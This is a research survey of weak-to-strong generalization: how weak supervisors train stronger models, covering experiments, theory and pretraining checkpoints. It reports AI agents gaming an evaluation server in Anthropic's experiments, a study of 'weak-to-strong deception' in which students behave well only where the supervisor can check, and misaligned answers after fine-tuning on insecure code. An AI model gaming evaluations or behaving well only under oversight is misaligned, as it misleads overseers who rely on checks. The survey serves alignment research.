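Suppose the strong model gives A a 30% chance of being better and the supervisor picks A. If the supervisor is good at this kind of example (r = 0.9, s = 0.1), the new probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%, so A is now favored. If the supervisor picks A equally often whichever reply is better, its label carries no information and the probability stays at 30%. The confidence loss also combines the student's prediction with the supervisor's, but it uses the same weight for every example.

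Another of the agents' methods kept the half of the weak labels that best fitted the strong model's internal representations, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. A similar filter had failed for EleutherAI, so small differences in design, data or tuning seem to matter a lot.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR, so the correct answers guided their search, as they partly did in the 2023 work. The agents also gamed the evaluation in ways the researchers had not foreseen, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. But the methods don't need correct labels, so trying them on new tasks is a fairer test.

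In that test, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much weaker for code. The researchers also tried the noisy-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which replies people found helpful. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise.

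Wen and colleagues attribute the Sonnet result to the first step, where the base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that their way of eliciting those preferences was too simple, since the model had to choose A or B in a single token without reasoning first. Either way, the method can correct a supervisor's mistakes only if the student learned something useful about the answer during pretraining.

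### Supervisors that share the student's mistakes

A student's own opinion is even more useful when it differs from the supervisor's. Li and Cai show mathematically that how useful a supervisor is depends on which of its errors the student learns. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tests a related idea, that language models gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own.

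To measure this, its authors needed a score that doesn't rise simply because both models are accurate. Two models that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right on 64% of questions and both be wrong on 4%, so they match on 68% by chance. The score is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

similarity = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

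If the two models match on 84% of questions, their similarity is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. The version in the experiments also uses the models' probabilities and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

The researchers paired four supervisors of 1B to 3B parameters with three students of 7B to 9B and trained each pair on 15 of the 2023 language tasks, for a total of 180 runs. Students gained much less on tasks where they resembled their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because a supervisor that is much more accurate than the untrained student can improve it more and also makes different mistakes. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation fell to −0.35. This weaker correlation is still unlikely to be due to chance, but it explains only about an eighth of the remaining variation.

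On average, the untrained students scored 75.1%, the supervisors 79.2%, and the students trained on the supervisors' labels 82.5%. Fine-tuning on correct labels, the usual ceiling, gave 86.3%. To separate the students' own knowledge from what the supervisor had passed on, the researchers looked at questions that either the supervisor or the strong model trained on correct labels got right, but not both. Students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the strong model got right and 42.2% of those that only the supervisor got right. The usual ceiling leaves out what the supervisor can add, and a student that fully used both sources could reach 89.2%.

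The same researchers compared 130 models on two broad benchmarks and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, AI supervisors will share more blind spots with the models they supervise. The researchers point out that these results are only correlational. To show that similarity itself reduces the gain, they would need to make a model less similar without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that.

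### When the student has a second goal

Average accuracy can hide which cases a student gets wrong. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Super(ficial)-alignment* whether a student might behave well on the cases its supervisor understands and badly on the rest, which they call weak-to-strong deception.

Smaller GPT-2 models supervised larger models, training them to prefer harmless replies to harmful ones. Some of the larger models also received a conflicting goal. In one version, an extra term in the loss rewarded the larger model whenever it preferred the harmful reply. A more realistic version added 4,000 examples of helpful replies, since being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless.

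The researchers counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 75%. They then looked at test cases that a student got right without the conflicting goal and wrong with it. The deception score is the share of these cases that the strong model knew and the supervisor did not. For example, if there are 100 of these cases and only the strong model knew 30 of them, the score is 0.3.

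Every score in the first set of experiments was around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. Scores rose as the gap between the models grew. Part of this rise is expected, because a stronger student knows more that its supervisor doesn't, but in the comparison Yang and colleagues plotted, the scores rose faster than the number of such cases. The pattern also appeared in preference training, where the student receives the supervisor's choice of reply but not its confidence in that choice.

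The experiment does not establish "deception" in the sense that the student identifies what its supervisor doesn't know and exploits it. The score counts only cases where the supervisor gives the right answer less than 75% probability, so its labels there are hesitant or wrong. Those labels would counteract a second goal least, even if the student had no representation of its supervisor's limits. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity in their runs without a conflicting goal. They did try training only on labels that were both correct and confident, and the scores did not fall. But that also removes the difficult cases from training, so nothing there teaches the student to be harmless in them.

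The cause may not matter much to someone relying on the supervisor. Either way, the student gets worse where its supervisor is least able to detect it, so spot checks would make the student look better than it is. The remedy that helped was bootstrapping through a medium-sized model, so that each supervisor's abilities covered more of its student's. This lowered the scores, but not close to zero.

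### Weak supervision of reasoning

Most of these tasks have two possible answers, whereas a reasoning model writes a long solution, and many different solutions can lead to the right answer. Reasoning models are usually trained with reinforcement learning that scores each solution by its final answer, so weak supervision can take the form of incorrect reference answers.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried this with a 1.7B supervisor that solved only 4.3% of the problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition. They trained an 8B student on the supervisor's answers to a different set of hard problems. The student's AIME score rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with randomly selected weak answers, to 26.6% with filtered ones, and to 27.4% with correct answers. Even after filtering, about three in ten of the weak answers were wrong.

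That student was a Qwen model, which seems to matter. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced part of a correct answer key with each model's most frequent wrong answers. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept most of their gains with up to 70% of the key wrong. Llama models got worse once half of it was wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text.

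A second test used correct answers but only eight problems. A 1.5B Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining took 302 training steps to reach its highest score on those eight, and by then it had gained 29.7 points on a separate set of 500 problems. A 3B Llama model needed only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Rahman and colleagues had a judge model read the solutions, and it found correct answers with reasoning that didn't support them more often in Llama's solutions than in Qwen's. Llama seems to have memorized the answers, which would also explain why it learned wrong ones so easily.

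Other experiments used no outside supervision. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own most common answer helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical training, and rewarding it for being confident eventually ruined performance in every setting. Training a student on its own judgments seems to require some outside signal as a check.

A smaller model can also supervise reasoning more directly, by giving its own probability for every token the student writes. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, compared ways of using such a teacher. Their own method needs a program that checks final answers. The checked answers give a direction, g, in which to adjust the student's token scores. The researchers also compare the teacher before and after its own reinforcement learning, which gives a direction d (scaled to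 length 1) for what the teacher learned. The student then moves along

g + λ(d · g)d

With λ = 0.5, the part of the student's own update that lies along the teacher's direction becomes half as large again, and the rest stays the same. The teacher can speed up learning that the checker supports but cannot set a goal of its own. These are the average scores for 4B teachers and 8B students:

| | Mathematics | Logic and puzzles |
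|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 |
| Student before training | 26.0 | 5.0 |
| Student trained with the checker alone | 39.4 | 41.8 |
| Student trained to imitate the teacher | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| Park and colleagues' method | 51.9 | 55.2 |

Each trained student's score is an average over five points during training, so it reflects how quickly the student learned as well as its final ability. Students that imitated the teacher improved quickly and then levelled off close to its score. The combined method scored well above the teacher, but it also used correct feedback from a checker, so the result doesn't come from weak supervision alone.

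Park and colleagues also tested two methods that train the student without a checker, using only the change in the teacher's predictions. The first applies that change to the student's original predictions and trains the student towards the result. It averaged 49.2 on three tasks, compared with 44.0 for the teacher and 45.7 for plain imitation. The second averaged 37.8, below the teacher. The first result is perhaps the closest parallel in reasoning to the 2023 experiments, because the student learned only from a teacher trained on correct answers and outperformed it.

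A supervisor too weak to solve a problem might still give useful comments. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to criticize a larger model's answer, which the larger model then revises. Training then teaches the larger model to answer as if it had seen the criticism. On an instruction-following test, a 14B student's score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On difficult science questions, a 4B student's score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The method keeps a criticism only if the revised answer is correct, so it too needs an answer key.

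Some of the benefit may come just from having a second try. Jin and colleagues gave the 14B model, with no further training, 16 attempts at each instruction-following task and counted a success if any attempt was right. The model succeeded on 77.8% of tasks without criticism and 90.8% with it. It still succeeded on 88.0% when the criticisms were chosen, where possible, from those that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one. On science questions, such criticisms removed the whole benefit, so the content of the criticism clearly mattered there. The comparison did not include a model revising its answers without criticism.

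### What fine-tuning can show about pretraining

The contrast between Qwen and Llama suggests that pretraining determines how much a model can learn from poor supervision, but the two families differ in many other ways. Rahman and colleagues therefore varied the training of a single model, the 3B Llama base model. They continued its pretraining on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned both the original and the further-pretrained model on 43,500 problems, using either full worked reasoning or just final solutions. Finally, they trained all the resulting models using reinforcement learning with weak supervision.

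The version with both the extra text and the worked reasoning did best in all three tests: one with eight problems, one with an answer key that was 70% wrong, and one that rewarded the model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Worked reasoning alone gave no useful gain with the faulty answer key and modest gains in the other two tests. The extra text alone helped slightly with the faulty key and failed in the other two.

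This is good evidence for the first of the three claims, that pretraining makes later weak supervision work. In a similar step in the 2023 study, a little extra training on chatbot conversations helped reward models. The newer result goes further because it shows that the text can need a second ingredient to help. Like the 2023 study, though, it lacks a comparison model trained on the same amount of unrelated text, in this case 52 billion tokens. Yao and colleagues instead test models at successive stages of pretraining.

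These experiments don't show that a weak signal works during pretraining. The mathematical text was curated and the worked solutions had verified answers, so both were fairly strong supervision. The weak signals came only after training on both.

Fine-tuning on weak labels is also brief. A student that sees a few thousand labels has little opportunity to learn its supervisor's habits, but a signal that runs throughout pretraining could give it billions of examples of them. Park and colleagues' imitation results suggest this could be a problem, because students that received the teacher's probabilities for every token soon stopped improving. However, those students had nothing else to learn from, while a student in pretraining would also be predicting ordinary text.

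## Mathematical results on when a student can beat its supervisor

Proving that a student ends up more accurate than its supervisor requires identifying something that stops the student from copying the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers have proposed several possibilities, including limits on what the student can represent, similarities between examples, and the order in which the student learns different patterns. The models in these proofs are far simpler than language models. In many of them, training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features, which represent what a model learned in pretraining.

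### Mistakes that the student can't represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied tasks where the answer is a number, such as how soluble a molecule is, and measured error by the squared difference. Their main result rests on three assumptions:

1. Of all the functions the student can express, it learns the one closest to the supervisor's labels.
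2. Those functions form a convex set, meaning that if the student can express two functions, it can also express any weighted average of them. A final linear layer on fixed features meets this condition.
3. The true answers are among the functions the student can express.

It then follows that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − D

where D is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's, which Charikar and colleagues call the misfit. The student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it disagrees with it.

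A case with only two questions shows why. Suppose the correct answers are 1 and 0, so the truth is the point (1, 0) on a plane. The student can represent only points on the horizontal axis, so its second answer is always 0. The supervisor answers (0.8, 0.6), and its error, the sum of squared differences from the truth, is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. The closest the student can get to these labels is (0.8, 0), which has an error of 0.2² = 0.04. The disagreement between student and supervisor is 0.6² = 0.36, which equals the student's improvement over the supervisor. This follows from Pythagoras' theorem, because the truth, the student and the supervisor form a right-angled triangle. For other convex sets, the angle at the student's corner can be wider than a right angle, and the student then improves by more than the disagreement.

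Suppose the supervisor answers (0.4, 0) instead. This point is on the horizontal axis, so the student copies it exactly. The disagreement is 0, and the student gains nothing. This supervisor has a slightly lower error than the other one, 0.36 instead of 0.40, but its student has nine times the error of the other student.

The student can do worse than its supervisor when the third assumption fails. If the truth moves to (1, 0.5) and the labels stay at (0.8, 0.6), the supervisor's error is only 0.05. The student still learns (0.8, 0), so its error is 0.29. The disagreement is still 0.36, but it now mostly reflects the student's own limitations. Charikar and colleagues saw this in simulations when they swapped the two models' roles, and the disagreement then matched the accuracy the student had lost. A large disagreement is therefore a sign of improvement only if the student's features suit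 the task.

A bigger model doesn't always have better features. In the simulations, an eight-layer network normally learned better features than a two-layer one from a form of pretraining on ten tasks with 2,000 examples each. When pretraining was reduced to five tasks with 250 examples each, the smaller network had better features, and the larger network lost accuracy by learning from the smaller one.

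Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students that can only approximate the truth and that see a limited number of labels. It adds error terms that shrink as the student's features improve and the number of labels grows. These terms can matter in practice. In one test, a pretrained model of molecules learned from eight much smaller models to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. The supervisor's error minus the misfit correctly identified the best student, but that student's actual error was 1.07, which exceeded the difference of 0.90 and so violated the simple inequality.

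The original result doesn't cover classification, which most weak-to-strong experiments use. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends it to a wide family of losses that includes cross-entropy. The paper also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of several models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows. Even this version doesn't directly apply to ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, because that changes every layer of a single network.

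### Mislabelled examples with well-labelled neighbours

A student may also avoid a mistake because copying it would conflict with other labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with a crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student can improve on this rule through label correction (correctly classifying reviews that the rule mislabelled) and coverage expansion (correctly classifying reviews that the rule didn't label).

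Both effects depend on which reviews count as neighbours. Two reviews might be neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other. The argument assumes that mislabelled and unlabelled reviews have many correctly labelled neighbours, and that the student gives most neighbours the same answer. Suppose the rule labels a glowing review negative because it praises a "horrible" villain, but many paraphrases of the review use "incredible" instead and are labelled correctly. A student that copied the mistake would tend to get those paraphrases wrong too, and would fit the labels worse overall.

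The strength of these connections is a number, c. For label correction, take any large enough group of correctly labelled reviews that some version of the student would get right. The share of mislabelled reviews with a neighbour in this group must be more than c times the group's share of all correctly labelled reviews. If c is 0.9 and the group contains half of the correctly labelled reviews, more than 45% of the mislabelled ones must have a neighbour in it. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer,

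student's error ≤ d + a(1 − 1.5c)

where a is the supervisor's error rate and d is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor. If a and d are both 20% and c is 0.9, the student's error is at most 13%. If c is only 0.5, the limit is 25%, which doesn't guarantee any improvement. A more general version allows the student to treat some neighbours differently.

Lang and colleagues tested this on real film reviews. The student was a linear classifier on top of features from a pretrained sentence model. Its error rates below are the worst of five training runs:

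| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error, where it gave a label | 11% | 33% |
| Measured c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Upper limit on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's error on the same reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on reviews without a label | 16% | 29% |

The theory correctly separated the class where the student corrected labels from the class where it didn't. The student also did much better than chance on reviews the rule had left unlabelled. But the test used only one dataset and one pair of words, and the researchers estimated c with a search that can miss the worst-connected group.

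The choice of student matters too. A classifier that only counts words could fit the rule perfectly by using only "incredible" and "horrible". It would then copy all of the rule's mistakes and be useless on the unlabelled reviews. The pretrained features made it harder to fit the rule this way, which supports the claim that pretraining makes later weak supervision work.

### Examples that contain both easy and hard patterns

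Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, built on this framework to work out which examples help most. In their account, an example can contain an easy pattern that both models can use, a hard pattern that only the student can use, or both. For instance, a supervisor might understand plain reviews but not sarcasm. If a sarcastic review ends with "avoid this film", the supervisor can label it correctly from the ending. The student can learn from that labeled review what sarcastic criticism looks like, and then recognize sarcasm in reviews that contain no plain criticism. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both patterns.

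In a simulation, a student with very few of these examples had trouble learning the hard pattern and sometimes got worse at the easy one. As the share of these examples rose, the student improved quickly and eventually approached the strong ceiling.

This account has a practical advantage, because developers can estimate the overlap density without any correct labels:

1. Set aside the examples on which the supervisor is least confident. These probably contain only the hard pattern.
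2. Compare the features of each remaining example with those of the examples set aside. The most similar ones probably contain both patterns.

An automatic method finds the cut-off in each step by looking for a sudden change in the scores. A developer with several sources of unlabelled data can run the procedure on a sample from each, then collect more from whichever source seems to have the most overlap. In experiments with pretrained models, Shin and colleagues found that weak-to-strong generalization occurred where the overlap density was high.

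The procedure relies on the supervisor having low confidence on examples it can't label reliably. If the supervisor confidently labels every sarcastic review as positive, the first step won't find those reviews. The procedure is therefore least reliable when the supervisor's errors are confident and systematic.

### Limits on the gain from disagreement

The misfit result gives a minimum improvement under strong assumptions. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assumed much less and found a maximum. For classification,

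E − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ E + C√D

where E is the supervisor's error, D is again the disagreement between the two models and C is a positive constant. The errors and the disagreement are KL divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another.

If D is zero, the student is exactly as good as its supervisor. The student can improve by at most C√D, but training on weak labels works by reducing D, which also lowers this limit. The bound also allows the student to be worse than its supervisor, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement.

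This is compatible with the misfit result, which Yao and colleagues also proved for a loss based on KL divergence. When D is small, √D is much larger than D, so the minimum and the maximum are far apart. For example, if D is 0.01, √D is 0.1.

A similar limit applies to calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The student's calibration error, measured on a scale from 0 to 2, can differ from the supervisor's by at most 2√(1 − e^(−D)). When D = 0.01, the limit is about 0.2, so a student that closely imitates an overconfident supervisor will also be overconfident.

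Yao and colleagues recommend an accurate, well-calibrated supervisor and warn against fitting its labels too closely. In their tests on harmless replies, students got worse with too much training, as in the 2023 experiments, and the largest GPT-2 model did worse than its supervisor. A developer can't use the limits to decide when to stop training, because C is unspecified and nobody can measure the student's true error without correct labels.

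### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

Some of these theories assume that the student can't fit its supervisor's function. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object that such a student may be only different from its supervisor, not stronger. The student in the two-question example, for example, can represent only one axis, while its supervisor uses both. Medvedev and colleagues instead study a student that could copy its supervisor exactly but stops training too early to do so.

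The supervisor and the student are both two-layer networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed, so there is no pretraining. The supervisor has few units and learns from unlimited correct answers, so all its errors come from its small size. The student has many more units (infinitely many in the proofs) and learns only from the supervisor's answers.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns some parts of a function faster than others. After training for time t, the student has learned a share

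1 − e^(−λt)

of each component of the supervisor's function. The value of λ is high for components that the network's features express strongly, which tend to be the simpler ones.

In the earlier example, the supervisor answers (0.8, 0.6) when the truth is (1, 0). Now the student can represent both axes, with λ equal to 1 for the horizontal axis and 0.01 for the vertical one. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the supervisor's horizontal component and 5% of the vertical one, so it answers about (0.79, 0.03). Its error is 0.04, about the same as that of the student with only one axis. If training continues to t = 500, the student learns nearly all of both components, so it nearly matches the supervisor's answer and its error rises to almost 0.40.

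This works only if the truth consists mainly of components that the student learns quickly, and the supervisor's mistakes are mainly in components that the student learns slowly. Medvedev and colleagues proved that this holds for some simple kinds of target. In linear networks, the student's error can be roughly proportional to the square of the supervisor's. For networks with ReLU, a standard nonlinear unit, they proved an exponent of 1.49 instead of 2, and their simulations suggested about 1.85. On the curve fitted to those simulations, a supervisor with an error of 0.3 produces a student with an error of about 0.13.

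*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that the student's error can scale as the square of the supervisor's error for ReLU networks when all parts of the target are equally complex. Like the result with the 1.49 exponent, this assumes that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which simulations support. If the target mixes simple and complex parts, the best stopping time may differ between them, and the improvement can be smaller.

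The square is also the limit. With errors scaled so that always answering zero scores 1, Medvedev and colleagues proved that

student's error ≥ ¾ × (supervisor's error)²

Their exact formula is slightly stricter. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 can't produce a student with an error below about 0.009, so there is still room for a large improvement. With a supervisor error of 0.9, the student's error is at least 0.65. Bootstrapping through a chain of students doesn't remove the limit. If the first supervisor's error is 0.9, no student in the chain gets below 0.47. In this setting, a supervisor that has learned almost nothing can't produce a good student. The proof covers students trained from zero by this method, and Medvedev and colleagues leave open whether more complex models have a similar limit.

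### Fitting every weak label and still getting the answer right

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) describes a case where the student fits all the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, and still becomes accurate. The task is to answer a yes-or-no question. The supervisor learns from n correct labels and then labels m new examples for the student, where m is much larger than n. Both are linear models with more features than training examples, so each can fit its labels perfectly, and each uses the smallest weights that do so.

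The student's features include all of the supervisor's, so it could imitate the supervisor perfectly. But the feature that determines the true answer stands out more among the student's features than among the supervisor's. Wu and Sahai proved that as the problem grows, the supervisor's accuracy can approach 50%, no better than guessing, while the student's approaches 100% if it has enough weak labels. With too few, the student's accuracy also approaches 50%. With one choice of settings, the number of weak labels, m, has to grow faster than n^1.1 for the student to succeed.

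Benign overfitting makes this possible. The student fits the wrong labels by making tiny adjustments to a huge number of minor features, and these have little effect on new questions. The weak labels are only slightly related to the truth, but over many examples their small hints add up in the feature that matters. The student's accuracy is

½ + arctan(signal / noise) / π

where the signal is the weight that reaches the true feature and the noise is the effect of everything else. If the noise is ten times the signal, accuracy is 53%. If they are equal it is 75%, and if the signal is ten times the noise it is 97%.

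Wu and Sahai do no language pretraining, but they treat the features in their set-up as the product of pretraining. Their proof assumes that the true answer depends on one of the student's most prominent features. If the student has the same features as the supervisor, its advantage disappears. They say that real tasks rarely match a model's features this neatly, so a real student would more likely move between two intermediate levels of accuracy. They also expect the student to go back to imitating the supervisor if the weak labels far outnumber the student's features.

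### Why relabelling can work better than fine-tuning

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about training directly on weak labels. In their model, the strong student already contains several "concepts", such as answering like an ordinary assistant or like a pirate. The supervisor uses the concept that the developers want, but does so badly. Fine-tuning moves the student from its original behaviour towards the supervisor's answers. If s is the share of its original behaviour that the student keeps,

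student's error ≥ (1 − s)²w + s²p

where w is the supervisor's systematic error and p is the student's error before fine-tuning. A student with s = 0 copies the supervisor, and one with s = 1 learns nothing. If w and p are both 0.4, even the best compromise leaves an error of at least 0.2.

Their alternative is to improve the labels before any fine-tuning. They put some weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, have it answer the remaining training questions, and then fine-tune it on those answers. The examples only have to show which concept is wanted, and the strong model supplies the content. Under the paper's assumptions, the influence of the wrong concepts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, even if those examples contain errors, though it shrinks more slowly with a worse supervisor.

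One training question asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. Falcon-7B, a small model told to talk like a pirate, named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, after seeing other pirate examples, kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman. The table shows results on a set of questions about common misconceptions, with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor and GPT-4o-mini as the student. GPT-4o scored the answers out of 10:

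| Training method | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Substitute for the confidence loss | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Bootstrapping taught the style but damaged the content, and the substitute for the confidence loss did the opposite. OpenAI's interface didn't allow a custom loss, so the substitute trained the student on both the supervisor's answer and the student's own answer to each question. The substitute is therefore not a fair test of the 2023 method.

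Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on weak labels often made it much worse at mathematics, while fine-tuning it on relabelled data improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from relabelled data. Somerstep and colleagues count a method as successful only if the student performs better than it did before fine-tuning.

This account has the same geometry as the misfit result, although the two seem to conflict. Relabelling replaces each weak label with one that the strong model's existing concepts could produce, much as the student in the two-question example moved (0.8, 0.6) to the nearest point on its axis. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student's limits make this correction during fine-tuning. Somerstep and colleagues assume that fine-tuning can teach the student its supervisor's errors, so the labels must be corrected first. Their view fits the 2023 result that, for the largest students, a few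 weakly labelled examples in a prompt worked at least as well as simple fine-tuning on a whole dataset.

### Where the theories agree and conflict

In every theory that predicts an improvement, the truth is easier for the student to learn than the supervisor's mistakes. The mistakes may be impossible for the student to represent, inconsistent with similar examples, slow to learn, or spread thinly over many minor features. A supervisor's accuracy doesn't show whether any of these conditions holds, so picking the most accurate supervisor can fail, as it did with the labels (0.4, 0).

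Theoretical results differ on whether the student needs to stop training early. In the random-feature networks, a student that trains to the end gains nothing, while Wu and Sahai's student fits every label and still succeeds. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines linear students with the same capacity as their supervisors. These students can also beat their supervisors after training to the end, depending on how many newly labelled examples they receive. A limited set of examples captures only part of the supervisor's function, and that part may contain more of the useful signal than of the errors, or the reverse.

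Much of this conflict comes from differences in the amount of data. Medvedev and colleagues give the student unlimited labels, so fitting them all means copying the supervisor everywhere. A student with fewer labels than features can fit every label and still differ from its supervisor on new questions. This is another reason to expect more copying from a weak signal that runs throughout pretraining than from brief fine-tuning.

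Results also appear to conflict on how bad a supervisor can be. Wu and Sahai's student does well with a supervisor barely better than chance, while Medvedev and colleagues prove that a very poor supervisor can't produce a good student. The results differ partly because they measure error differently. Suppose the correct answers are 1 and −1, and a student answers 0.1 and −0.1. Its squared error on each question is 0.81, close to the 1 it would get by always answering zero, but all its answers are right if only the sign counts.

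Results also differ on whether weak supervision can make error fall at a faster rate as models and data grow, or only reduce it by a fixed factor. An earlier analysis of linear regression found no change in the rate. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) finds that a faster rate is possible when the models use random features and a penalty on large weights.

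Many of these proofs keep the student's features fixed, which is the largest gap in applying them to pretraining. Some newer work goes further. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes a student that uses its prior knowledge to choose what to ask the supervisor, then trains on the answers over many steps. In their 2026 work on pretraining, Yao and colleagues prove that a good enough starting point lets the student improve until the supervisor's systematic errors limit it. Both still assume that the student has useful knowledge before it trains on the weak labels.

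A weak signal during pretraining could change the student's features. In the two-question example, the student beats its supervisor because it has no vertical axis. If a signal from the same supervisor had taught it that axis during pretraining, it could represent (0.8, 0.6) exactly, and the gain from later weak labels could disappear. A signal that strengthened the horizontal axis would have the opposite effect. The proofs don't establish which effect is more likely in a language model.

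## Measurements at successive stages of pretraining

Many of the theories assume that the student has useful features before it sees any weak labels. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao and colleagues tested how much pretraining this takes. They gave the same weak supervision to a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model that its developers save during pretraining.

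### The same weak labels at hundreds of checkpoints

The students were all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. The supervisors were 1-billion-parameter models from the same two families. The task was to predict which of two replies was better, based on helpfulness in one dataset and harmlessness in the other.

Yao and colleagues divided each dataset into three sets of 4,000 examples: one with correct labels for the strong ceiling, one for the supervisor to label, and one for testing. They froze the pretrained model and trained only a linear head, a final layer that turns the model's activations into a probability. They trained each student for one pass over the weak labels and averaged the results over five random seeds.

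Weak-to-strong generalization failed at about the first 15 Pythia checkpoints. Accuracy then rose above the supervisor's and levelled off, though it continued to fluctuate. The general pattern was the same for OLMo and on both datasets.

The failures make up a tenth of the checkpoints but less than 3% of the training. According to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Pythia's developers saved the model at steps 0 and 1, then at each doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) confirms that each step uses 2,097,152 tokens. The 15th checkpoint is therefore from step 4,000, after about 8.4 billion of 300 billion tokens.

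### Linear probes and pretraining loss as predictors

Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes on each checkpoint's activations, using correct labels. Probe accuracy rose early and then fluctuated, much as the students' accuracy did. The table shows how well final-layer probe accuracy and the model's loss on ordinary text predicted the students' accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints. R² is the share of the variation between checkpoints that a straight-line fit accounts for:

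| Model and task | R² for probe accuracy | R² for loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The probe predicted better in three settings and about equally well in the fourth. Rank correlation, which considers only the order of the checkpoints, also favors the probe in three settings, but with a different exception, OLMo on harmlessness. The overall result fits the theoretical argument in *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) that pretraining loss can be a poor guide to later performance. According to the paper, post-training needs a model that already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

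Some correlation between the probe and the student is unavoidable in this design, because both are linear classifiers on a frozen model's activations. They differ mainly in that the probe learns from correct labels and the student from weak ones. Fine-tuning the whole student would have been a stronger test.

The correlation also depends on the choice of checkpoints. Pythia's first 50 end at step 39,000, about 27% of the way through pretraining, so they include the whole early rise. Almost anything that improves with training will correlate with the students' accuracy over that period. The correlation is much less useful for choosing among late checkpoints.

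### Fluctuations at later checkpoints

Yao and colleagues attribute the plateau to the supervisor, whose errors limit how accurate the student can become. This may explain why accuracy stops rising, but it explains the fluctuations less well. The supervisor stays the same from one checkpoint to the next, and the probes also fluctuated, even though they learned from correct labels.

The checkpoints may differ in how well they generalize. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a few arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, followed by one whose answer was 8. A model that continues the pattern answers 4. On problems like this, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and about 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout.

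Fine-tuning results varied similarly. When Wen, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints on insecure code, some gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions and others became slightly safer. They suspect that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which the model uses. They did not test weak supervision, but a student's response to weak labels might vary for the same reason.

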